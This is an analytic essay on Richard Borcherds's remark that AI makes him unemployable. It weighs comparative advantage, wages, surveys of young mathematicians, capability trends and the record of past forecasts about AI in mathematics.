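The AI has an *absolute advantage* in both jobs, meaning it produces more than the person does in the same time. *Comparative advantage* depends on what each gives up to do a job. In an hour, the AI can produce either 20 lessons or 10 proofs, so it gives up half a proof for each lesson. The person gives up only a fifth of a proof per lesson, and so has the comparative advantage in teaching despite being four times slower at it.

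Suppose a university needs five lessons and wants as many proofs as possible from one hour of each worker's time. If the AI gives the lessons, it spends 15 minutes on them and produces 7.5 proofs in the time left. The person can add one, for a total of 8.5. If the person gives the lessons instead, the AI can spend the whole hour on proofs and produce 10. Without the person, the university would get only 7.5 proofs, so it gains 2.5 by employing somebody who is worse at everything.

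AI's lead over Borcherds is probably uneven in this way too. It is very large in settling open problems and, judging by the tutoring trials, seems much smaller in teaching. Whenever a lead is uneven, the weaker side has a comparative advantage in something. So if Borcherds means that he has nothing useful left to do, his conclusion doesn't follow.

### Twenty-five cents an hour

Comparative advantage determines which job the person should do, but not what the job pays. Suppose an hour of the AI's time costs $1. A lesson from the AI then costs 5 cents, and if the person's lessons are no better, nobody will pay more than 5 cents for those either. The person can give five lessons in an hour, so the hour is worth 25 cents, which is not enough to live on. Teaching is still the right choice, because an hour of proving would bring in only 10 cents.

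This assumes that you can buy as many AI hours as you like for $1 each. Suppose instead that computing is so scarce that nobody can get more, and that people will pay $100 for a proof. An hour of the AI's time is now worth $1,000, since it can make ten proofs. Each lesson it gives takes $50 worth of its time, so the person's five lessons are worth $250. The person now earns a thousand times as much, although the AI's lead hasn't changed. We can therefore infer very little about Borcherds's wage from how much better AI is than him unless we also know how scarce AI is.

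AI doesn't seem very scarce in mathematics. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, puts the marginal cost of a fairly good result from existing systems at a few dollars. The most famous results cost far more, but so does employing a professor. Borcherds may only mean that no one would pay a professor's salary for theorems and lessons if equally good ones cost a few dollars, which is a much better argument than the one Ricardo refutes.

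### Weavers and horses

Hindustan Times' *UC Berkeley professor stops grading students' homework over AI use* reports that Borcherds compares what is happening to mathematicians with what looms did to hand weavers and what cars did to horses. Those two cases ended differently. Weavers who lost their trade often suffered badly, but a loom could only weave, so there was other work for them and their children. A horse could still pull a cart after the car arrived, and presumably had a comparative advantage in some kinds of pulling. But its hay and stable came to cost more than the pulling was worth, and it couldn't learn another trade.

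Borcherds's evidence is about mathematics, so it supports only the milder comparison, with the weaver. The comparison with the horse would require AI to beat people at nearly everything that anyone will pay for. However, weavers could move to work that machines did badly, but AI is also improving very fast at some of the jobs mathematicians usually move to. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) names software engineering and AI research as examples.

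By April 2026 some mathematicians had left universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). So, at least for now, the companies that build AI systems see a reason to employ mathematicians.

AI as Normal Technology also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because a model's abilities are only one of the things that determine how people use it. This argument is less convincing for open problems than for most work, since a correct proof from a laboratory settles the problem for everyone at once. It is more convincing for the rest of a professor's job, which involves students, colleagues and meetings.

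### What a university pays for

The worked example treats a professor as a supplier of proofs and lessons. Litt thinks mathematicians have two aims, to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians, and he considers educating the public a substantial part of the job. If he is right, a university that hired Borcherds for his theorems was using them as evidence of something else it wanted, and AI has now made that evidence unreliable.

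Several mathematicians have therefore suggested judging candidates differently. The number theorist Frank Calegari wants hiring committees to give less weight to publication lists and more to technical skill, breadth and ideas about where mathematics should go, according to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*. IT之家's *芝加哥大学教授：AI 时代数学人才招聘将更看重研究愿景与表达能力* reports that he thinks a 30-minute conversation is enough to tell someone with a vision from someone who mass-produces poor papers with AI. In the same article, Steven Strogatz of Cornell says that mathematicians with "rizz", or charm, are now worth more because they can explain AI's results and draw new questions from them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have always received it for proofs.

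AI is arguably still behind people at building theories, asking questions and explaining, but Litt thinks it would be unwise to reward those skills for that reason, because models improve much faster than universities change. The same objection applies to defending Borcherds's job by pointing to the one exception Borcherds makes. If human advantages are as short-lived as he expects, a department could appoint somebody for thirty years to build theories and find that AI had caught up after two. Calegari's interview avoids part of the problem because it is meant to find out whether a person understands mathematics, which is worth knowing whatever AI can do.

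Borcherds doesn't expect Berkeley to act on his conclusion any time soon. According to Infobae's *Profesor de Berkeley deja de calificar exámenes en línea* (2026), he thinks academic "inertia" could keep his department much as it is for years, and compares this to printed journals, which he thinks have been completely useless for two decades but are still published. So when he says "There is no reason to employ me", he is judging whether his job is justified, without predicting that he will lose it.

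Inertia also protects some people much more than others. A professor with tenure keeps the post even if the university would no longer create it, so any savings have to come from people it hasn't hired yet. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests that fewer students will eventually apply for doctorates in response, and that the decline may be five to seven years away. That timeline is a guess, and it may be too long given how graduate students felt in the autumn of 2026.

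### The case for more mathematicians

Some mathematicians draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asks us to imagine that an AI has designed a fusion power plant on principles nobody had thought of, and that robots are ready to build it. The plant would produce one terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors.

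Sahai (2026, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*) would want communities of people to understand why the plant's design works before anyone approved it. The AI could supply a proof that the plant was safe, but the proof would cover only a model of the plant. People would still have to judge whether the model matches the real plant, how good the experiments were and which questions nobody has asked. Experience with older plants won't help much, because the design is new. Sahai wants society to keep a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people for such cases, and many research groups to each spend a term or a year absorbing a set of AI's ideas.

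This avoids the 25-cent wage better than anything in Ricardo. An AI can sell lessons for 5 cents and so hold down what a person can charge for them, but it can't sell human understanding without humans. It can only make that understanding easier to acquire. If a government decides that people must understand the plant, it has to pay people to understand it, however cheap AI is.

Sahai considers two replies. One is that AI could also answer the remaining questions and then decide whether to build the plant. He takes this seriously, but rejects it because enormous decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understood. The other reply is that AI will help each mathematician so much that we'll need fewer of them. He answers that people can understand difficult things only at a human pace. Understanding the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in October would take 1,860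 person-years if five people spent a year on each. But many of those results need far less attention, and AI is already helping people digest proofs faster. Sahai himself says that GPT-6 Astra was instrumental in drafting his essay.

His example is also much more urgent than most mathematics. No one's safety depends on whether five people understand the cycle double cover conjecture. Sahai partly accepts this, since he asks mathematicians to apply their skills to problems far from their usual interests. Borcherds might be quite useful in the reserve, since he is now studying quantum field theory, according to Infobae.

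Litt reaches a similar conclusion without the power plant. He imagines a machine that proves theorems, explains them beautifully, knows what we find interesting and asks better questions than we do. He thinks we would need more human mathematicians than ever, because the machine's answers would not by themselves give anyone understanding. His claim is stronger than Sahai's because he grants AI every ability Borcherds says it has, as well as the one Borcherds says it lacks.

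But Litt's conclusion assumes that we value human understanding. Mathematicians obviously do, though it is less clear how many mathematicians taxpayers will support for that reason. Litt also doesn't expect the change to happen by itself. In an August talk called *The End of Mathematics*, he described a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but human understanding stalls because universities keep rewarding the wrong things. Tao, who published Sahai's essay on his blog, also wants AI tools to sustain the mathematical community rather than simply solve its open problems. These are good proposals, but Borcherds was talking about the reasons an employer has now.

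Faster AI might also create work at later stages of research. Lean already does most of the proof checking, so mathematicians would mainly be left with understanding the proofs. That work helps Sahai's and Litt's case only if somebody is willing to pay for it.

### Who is leaving

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers have the most to lose, because they have trained for jobs they don't yet have. On 29 October, three mathematics students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said they were less likely to continue in academic mathematics than they had been in mid-July, and 9% said more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*.

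Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* gives more of the results:

- 76.3% expected AI to make permanent university posts harder to get.
- 76.5% felt less motivated to work on hard problems.
- About as many said they would not be happy if AI solved a problem they had spent months or years on.
- 69% feared that research money would move from universities to AI companies.
- 59% doubted that mathematics would still be an interesting and meaningful career for them in ten years.

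The 70% are young mathematicians who said they were less likely to stay, which doesn't mean they are all leaving. Someone whose chance of staying has dropped from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who has already decided to leave. The students ran the survey through a Google Form, so people who were upset may have been more likely to fill it in. According to VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*, they closed it just after OpenAI's October release, so it mostly records how people felt before the biggest results of the autumn.

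Money is another possible cause. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists in the United States, taken soon after the government began changing its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier, even though AI was not doing their research for them. The MIT survey covered changes since mid-July 2026, when the major AI results began, so AI is probably the main reason for the change it found. But some respondents may already have been close to leaving.

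There are few firm numbers on hiring and enrolment. Boston Review says the United States lost 200 mathematics PhDs in a single year, but it mentions the loss while calculating how many PhDs the AI companies could afford to fund, which suggests that the cause was a lack of funding. According to Krone, Borcherds told his podcast host that many young researchers are worried and some are dropping out. Borcherds is well placed to hear about such cases at Berkeley, but not to count them elsewhere.

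Borcherds doesn't know what to tell students. He said in October that he had asked ChatGPT, which couldn't answer the question either. KQED's *Is Math a Canary in the AI Coal Mine?* (2026) reports that Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, still enthusiastically encourages students to enter the field. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised $15 million for a fund to support mathematicians, but that is unlikely to change many students' plans.

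### One more better mathematician

The n-plus-one argument is supposed to show that none of this is so bad. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. There have always been n people better at mathematics than Borcherds.
2. That did him no harm.
3. AI is one more of the same.
4. If n better mathematicians do him no harm, n plus one do him no harm either.

Step 4 has the form of the inductive step in a proof by induction. If it held for every n, it would be fine for everyone in the world to be better than Borcherds. So it can't hold for every n, although it is plausible enough for a single step from a number he was already used to.

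Step 2 is true of Borcherds but not of everybody. Sahai remembers fellow undergraduates who could follow new mathematics, only more slowly than the best students. Nearly all of them gave up on research. They saw n people ahead of them and drew Borcherds's other conclusion, that there was no place for them. The people who can say that being outperformed by n people did them no harm are mostly those who stayed in research, and Borcherds, a Fields Medalist, is an extreme example.

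The third step is the weakest. The n people each had one body and limited working hours, and they left many problems alone, including moonshine, which Borcherds worked on. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they needn't leave any problems for others. Hugo Duminil-Copin is a Fields Medalist who works on percolation, the study of how fluids or connections spread through random networks. He found that the October release included claimed proofs for every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, whereas no human rival had ever claimed to solve them all. In a lament quoted in Calegari's *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), he wrote that he had expected only some of them to be there.

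The first conclusion also depends on the fact that AI, unlike the n people, can be copied. Those people were scarce and expensive, and all of them already had jobs, so they never threatened Borcherds's job. AI might threaten it because it is plentiful and cheap. So the more seriously we take "no reason to employ me", the less AI seems like just another addition to the n people.

Calegari has a partial answer to Duminil-Copin. He compares his situation with that of group theorists after the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification in 1983, though others needed about two more decades to finish one case. The famous problem was gone and many mathematicians lost interest, but good questions remained, including John Conway's favourite, why the Monster exists at all. Borcherds's own career supports Calegari, because he proved the moonshine conjecture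 nine years after the announcement, and the Monster led to a new subject even though it had already been classified.

Calegari also thinks the famous conjectures are often only the first natural questions that people got stuck on. Since he was 15, he has wondered about the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 and so on. Roger Apéry proved that this number isn't a fraction. The proof has inspired Calegari for more than thirty years because it hints at a connection between two areas that nobody has fully explained, not because of the result itself.

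This is a good reason to think that mathematics won't run out of problems. It is less comforting for an individual mathematician, because an AI that solved the old problems may well solve the new ones too. Calegari admits that the classification reduced interest in group theory, and a student who had just qualified in the field would have had trouble finding a job in it.

### When n was zero

For the best mathematician in the world, n is zero. Going from zero to one is a bigger change than going from 50 to 51, because that person loses a position that nobody else had. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of everyone who is the best at one narrow thing, which includes many professors. Beginners have a different complaint. A new student has a huge n but can expect to reduce it with years of work, but Borcherds says that someone starting now will probably always be behind AI.

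Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, think the comparison is a mistake. They ask why the value of pursuing mathematics should depend on being better at it than someone or something else. They also don't want mathematicians to fall back on creativity or taste if the point is still to beat the machine. A theorem is no truer because a distinguished person proved it, and understanding it enriches a person no matter who proved it first.

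This answers the objection about n being zero, and it repairs Borcherds's argument, because step 3 no longer has to be true. If the worth of doing mathematics never depended on rank, it doesn't matter whether AI counts as one better mathematician or ten thousand. The repaired argument won't persuade people who went into mathematics to be first, and they may have done some of the best work.

People often cite chess as evidence that they can live with being outperformed. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, and Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that chess is thriving. But it also expresses doubt that mathematics without AI could survive as an academic field, because anyone who cares about applications will want AI's discoveries. People also pay to watch chess tournaments between humans, while hardly anyone would pay to watch a human prove a lemma. Chess therefore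 supports Borcherds's calm about mathematics as an activity. It equally supports his gloom about being paid to do it, since very few people make a living by playing chess.

### Calm and grief

Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields Medalist, agrees with Borcherds about nearly all the facts, but he isn't calm about them. "I'm definitely grieving," he told Curt Jaimungal shortly after receiving his medal, in a podcast quoted in Twyman's *The Last Generation of Mathematicians*. Part of him had thought he would be in academia forever. Coda Story reports that Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, wrote on 2 August that she had spent the day "crashing out" and that top mathematicians she knew were doing the same. Terence Tao is doing very little mathematics and says he is on a "war footing", Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*. Among other things,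 he worries that young mathematicians may lose years of work.

Others are more cheerful. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed at a congress in July were optimistic about what AI would do for their own research, at least in the near future. Those interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement, but in October Avigad (2026) wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* that he found the responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive and encouraging, which surprised the technology people he told. People who write essays for Tao's blog may be coping better than average.

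People who agree about what AI can do feel very differently about it, so the facts alone can't explain why Borcherds is calm. It probably helps that he is in his sixties, with tenure and a Fields Medal, and that he has already proved the moonshine conjecture, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else can do it first. A second-year doctoral student whose thesis problem was in the October release has none of these advantages. His temperament must matter too, because many secure and famous people would mind a great deal.

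Borcherds called it somewhat unsettling to have spent his life training hard at something that AI now does better. The n-plus-one argument alone would give him no reason to feel this, because the n people had been better than him all along. But those people had also spent their lives training, and he seems not to have minded being worse than people who had worked just as hard. AI, by his own account, was producing complete nonsense only a few years ago.

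## Whether AI will stay ahead, and how much one expert's word counts

If AI could go from complete nonsense to beating a Fields Medalist in a few years, it matters a great deal what it does in the next few. Borcherds has made three forecasts about this:

- In October 2026 he told the *Daily Californian* that "nothing human mathematicians can do" would be beyond AI's power to do better within a few years, provided that AI went on improving as fast as it was then. Mint gives the English wording.
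- On the November podcast he said that AI would probably always be ahead of somebody who starts studying mathematics now.
- He also said there that he didn't expect to keep his own remaining advantages for very long.

Only the first includes a condition and something like a date. Krone keeps the condition but adds that human mathematicians could soon be superfluous. That is a different claim, because someone worse than AI at every task can still be useful.

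### From a steady rate to nothing left

The October forecast is that no task will be left if the present rate continues. But some tasks could be left even if it does.

The word "nothing" makes the forecast depend on the task at which AI improves most slowly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI gains 10 points a year at proving theorems, where it is already ahead, and 1 point a year at inventing definitions, where it is 10 points behind. It would take ten years to catch up at inventing definitions, even though its average gain across the two tasks is 5.5 points a year. So for the forecast to hold, AI must improve fast enough at every task, including theory-building, where Borcherds reportedly finds it weak.

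Borcherds's prediction also requires people to run out of new tasks. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician, argued in a 2014 book that whenever computers take over some kind of research, mathematicians reclassify it as computation and move on. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, said much the same at a press conference that month, according to Understanding AI. He expects people to supply new theories while AI fills in the technical details, a category he expects to keep growing. Moving on to new tasks has worked for a long time, but it only works if people can find them faster than AI learns them. Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers, which is roughly what Borcherds is predicting.

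The forecast about students requires much weaker assumptions. Even if AI had stopped improving on the day of the podcast, a first-year student would still have to become better than the AI of November 2026. That looks close to hopeless for settling open problems, but the student would have a real chance at building theories, unless AI improves there too. For problem-solving, the "always" forecast is the safer one, even though it sounds bolder, because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

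### Fourteen points a year

The best general measure of how fast AI is improving now is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. On this index, GPT-5, the best model in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best when it came out in June 2024.

Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the 13 models that set a record on release. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). The line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% range of about 164.5 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of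 the range.

A difference of a few points may not mean much. Globaia, which also reports the 174, puts GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023, while Epoch's September data puts it at 126, presumably because old scores shift a little when Epoch recalculates the index. Still, the premise of Borcherds's forecast has held so far, since AI improved at least as fast in the weeks after he made it as it had before.

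But this rate is only two years old. Before reasoning models, the top score rose by about 6 points a year, and extending that line to November 2026 would have given a score of about 146. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when the rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15, so even the date depends on the method. The rate rose that time, but it could rise or fall at the next change. Borcherds extends his line by "a few years", while Epoch extends its own only to 1 January 2027, when the range is already ten points wide.

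The index also did not reflect the mathematical advances that impressed Borcherds. In July 2026, AI proved the cycle double cover conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but no model that month beat the index record that Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored 161, two points below the trend. A slow rise in general ability can apparently carry AI past a threshold in one subject, and the index does not show where the next threshold is.

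The index also doesn't include people, so there is no score at which AI overtakes a mathematician. Epoch AI has a separate mathematics index, but it is also built from tests with set questions, from school competitions up to FrontierMath. We would learn very little from another 14-point rise about whether AI had become good at inventing definitions, which is where the October forecast is most likely to fail.

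### Earlier forecasts

Events have already tested several other forecasts about AI and mathematics.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alain Connes, 2000: the Millennium Prize problems are "totally inaccessible to computers" | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Grant Sanderson, about 2023: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad will be one more benchmark, not a sign of general ability | Models reached that standard in 2025, with no sudden leap in everything else |
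| Daniel Litt, January 2026: AI will solve no Millennium problem by itself within ten years | It took eight months |
| Litt, January 2026: a 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | It took ten months |
| Alberto, August 2026: a later version of OpenAI's Astra solves the Riemann hypothesis in 2027 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude did it in November 2026 |

All of them except Sanderson expected AI to achieve less, and later, than it did. Even Alberto, who wrote just after the remarkable results of July and had no professional pride at stake, expected progress to be slower than it was and picked the wrong company.

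Litt's forecasts deserve the most attention because he put numbers on them. In March 2025 he offered 3-to-1 odds against AI being able, by 2030, to regularly produce papers by itself that were as good as the best few of 2025, at no more than the cost of a human expert. He and his opponent put that cost at about $100,000 a paper. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that AI's chance still seemed to be about 25%, or a little more. In February he wrote that he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). AI disproved the unit distance conjecture three months later, so he changed his mind on much weaker evidence than Borcherds had in the autumn.

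His 15% estimate for the Riemann hypothesis wasn't necessarily a mistake, since things with a 15% chance happen fairly often. But he didn't expect AI to be the cause. He thought the most likely route was for somebody to adapt André Weil's proof of a similar statement about curves, and he said AI progress had hardly changed his estimate.

Terence Tao's forecasts are harder to score. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview with him from March 2026 has a chapter called "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". According to a summary of the episode, AI contributes breadth and people contribute depth, and AI's success rate on individual problems was one or two percent. At an OpenAI event around the same time, Tao and his host concluded that frontier research still depended on human judgement and creativity. The evidence since then has been mixed. Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof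 together, which makes it a hybrid of sorts, but the Navier–Stokes solution and most of OpenAI's October results needed much less from people. The forecast can't be proved wrong yet, because "a lot longer" has no date, but people's share of the work has shrunk quickly.

According to the opinion column in The New Indian Express that also has his strip-mining remark, Tao said in October that nobody should expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and that it would take a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. If he did, one of the best-informed people in the world was wrong by 24 years about something that happened within weeks. But the column gives no source for the estimate, so it would be unfair to hold him to it.

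### What the errors tell us

It is tempting to conclude that, because forecasters keep underestimating AI, Borcherds's "few years" is probably too long. There are some problems with this.

The errors are not independent. Apart from Connes, the people whose forecasts were too slow mostly failed to foresee the same event, the jump in AI's ability during the summer and autumn of 2026, so their errors don't show that AI always advances faster than people predict. Borcherds made his forecast after the jump, so he may have overcorrected for it.

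People have also been too optimistic. As Litt understands it, when Weil proved his result about curves, mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to follow soon, but more than seventy years passed without one. He also jokes that in AI forecasting five years means "soon" and anything longer means anywhere from five years to never. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s gave similar figures. By that standard, "a few years" mostly means that Borcherds feels it is close. Some optimists have forecast well, though. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the Jacobian counterexample showed language models could eventually become the "supermathematician" that Christian Szegedy of Google had warned about some five years earlier.

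The most useful forecast in the table may be Sanderson's. Patel asked him whether an AI that won olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can, given how hard the problems are. Sanderson thought not, and he was right. The forecasters who said AI couldn't do some particular task were wrong, and so was the suggestion that an AI able to do one very hard task could do all the others. Borcherds's October forecast relies partly on a similar inference, from AI's recent success at open problems to everything a mathematician does.

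So we should distrust anyone who says that AI won't solve a particular stated problem for ten years. The record is much weaker evidence that no task at all will be left by 2030. None of these forecasts was about when AI would build a major theory. It seems no one can be much more precise about that than Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. It is confident that AI will develop this kind of creativity and guesses that this will happen "sooner rather than later", but declines to say whether it will take months, years or decades.

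### Borcherds as a witness

Borcherds knows how good he is at mathematics and can judge a piece of mathematics better than almost anyone, so he is well placed to compare himself with today's AI. But his expertise doesn't make him an authority on how fast AI will improve, which depends on computing power, training methods and money. Even Litt, who follows AI far more closely than most mathematicians do, was wrong by at least nine years in his prediction about the Millennium problems.

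Even about what AI can do now, Borcherds's claim is a personal judgment rather than a measurement. In the second round of the First Proof challenge, by contrast, anonymous specialists graded four AI systems' answers. Nature reports that the systems fell short of top mathematicians when the results came out on 10 June. A month later GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Measurements go out of date too, but readers can check what was measured. Borcherds was presumably comparing his whole working life, including the weeks when nothing worked, with a list of AI's published successes, which would make anyone look bad.

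His modesty may have the same effect. Someone who has always thought other people were ahead of him will find it easy to add AI to the list. But people don't usually announce that a machine is better at their job than they are, and we tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest. Borcherds has tenure and a Fields Medal, so he risked less by saying this than most people would, and the same statement would be more convincing from a young lecturer at a job interview.

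Neither Krone nor Mint mentions any tie between Borcherds and an AI company. That counts in his favour, because an AI company gains when famous people exaggerate how good its products are.

Borcherds's remark is also weaker evidence than it would be if somebody had picked a Fields Medalist at random and asked, because striking remarks are more likely to be reported. Krone's article presents his "juiciest" remarks as already circulating on social media, and leaves his doubts about AI and new theories almost to the end. There are dozens of living Fields Medalists. If only three of them thought AI was better than they were at everything, newspapers could still run three striking stories, and the views of the others would go unreported.

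Such remarks can also be used in policy arguments. At the mathematicians' congress in July, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI's reporter to a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study. Borcherds's statement "There is no reason to employ me" would be very useful in another such report, whatever he meant by it.

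### What other mathematicians say

The interviews at that congress are the best available comparison. The reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from new Fields Medalists to people about to start graduate school. The article describes no method for choosing them, so they were presumably whoever was there and willing to talk. People who travel to a mathematics congress are probably more enthusiastic about the profession's future than those who don't.

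Many of them said AI helped with their research in limited ways, and seemed to expect this to continue. Most often they used it to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule) with special properties he needed, as one part of a larger project. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, was the heaviest user. He pays $200 a month for an AI tool that fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts, but he decides on the project and the methods before he asks it for anything. Several people thought AI would not be good at theory-building, so Borcherds's exception was already a common view in July.

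These accounts don't contradict Borcherds's much, although they sound very different. The mathematicians were describing public models they had used up to July, while Borcherds spoke more than three months later, after Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's October release. Some of the optimists may well have changed their minds since. The reporter thought the basic structure of the field would have survived if progress had stopped at that point, but thought progress was unlikely to stop.

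Jacob Tsimerman was the clearest dissenter, and his forecast is a little narrower than Borcherds's. He expects AI to become superhuman very soon at what mathematicians "currently do", which leaves room for them to do something else. He isn't persuaded by the theory-building exception, pointing out that people used to say AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win contests but would never do research.

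Unlike Borcherds, Tsimerman has an obvious tie, since he was about to join OpenAI's safety team. Twyman quotes his podcast host as calling the move temporary. But *Requiem for a Field?* mentions that Tsimerman had explained his views in an exchange with Litt before he announced the move. His forecast therefore seems more likely to have led him to the job than to have resulted from it, although he may already have been talking to OpenAI at the time of the exchange.

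Martin Hairer, another Fields Medalist, gave a more reassuring interview to the New York Times in February. EPFL's *Professor Martin Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research* (2026) sums up its themes as the limits of AI at proving original results and the "enduring role of human creativity". He and Borcherds may not actually disagree, because their statements are nine months apart and Hairer's view of the models of February tells us very little about what he would say now.

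Timothy Gowers spoke on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, so he had seen some of what Borcherds saw. He didn't want to say that it was all over for human mathematicians, but added, "I certainly don't want to say it's not all over." Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* quotes him and describes a meeting that OpenAI held for mathematicians in August. The meeting started from the assumption that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so that everyone could discuss what to do about it. That is a sensible way to plan, but the mathematicians' willingness to discuss the assumption doesn't show that they agreed with it.

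Nobody seems to have surveyed mathematicians about whether AI is better than they are. The MIT students' survey asked graduate students and postdocs about their careers and motivation. According to a post on Planet Musings, most of the mathematicians in "100+ reactions to 100+ solutions", a compilation of responses to OpenAI's October release, wonder how they personally will withstand what AI can already do. But the compilation includes only people who chose to write something. A better survey would pick mathematicians at random, ask them separately about proving, explaining and inventing, and repeat the questions every few months.
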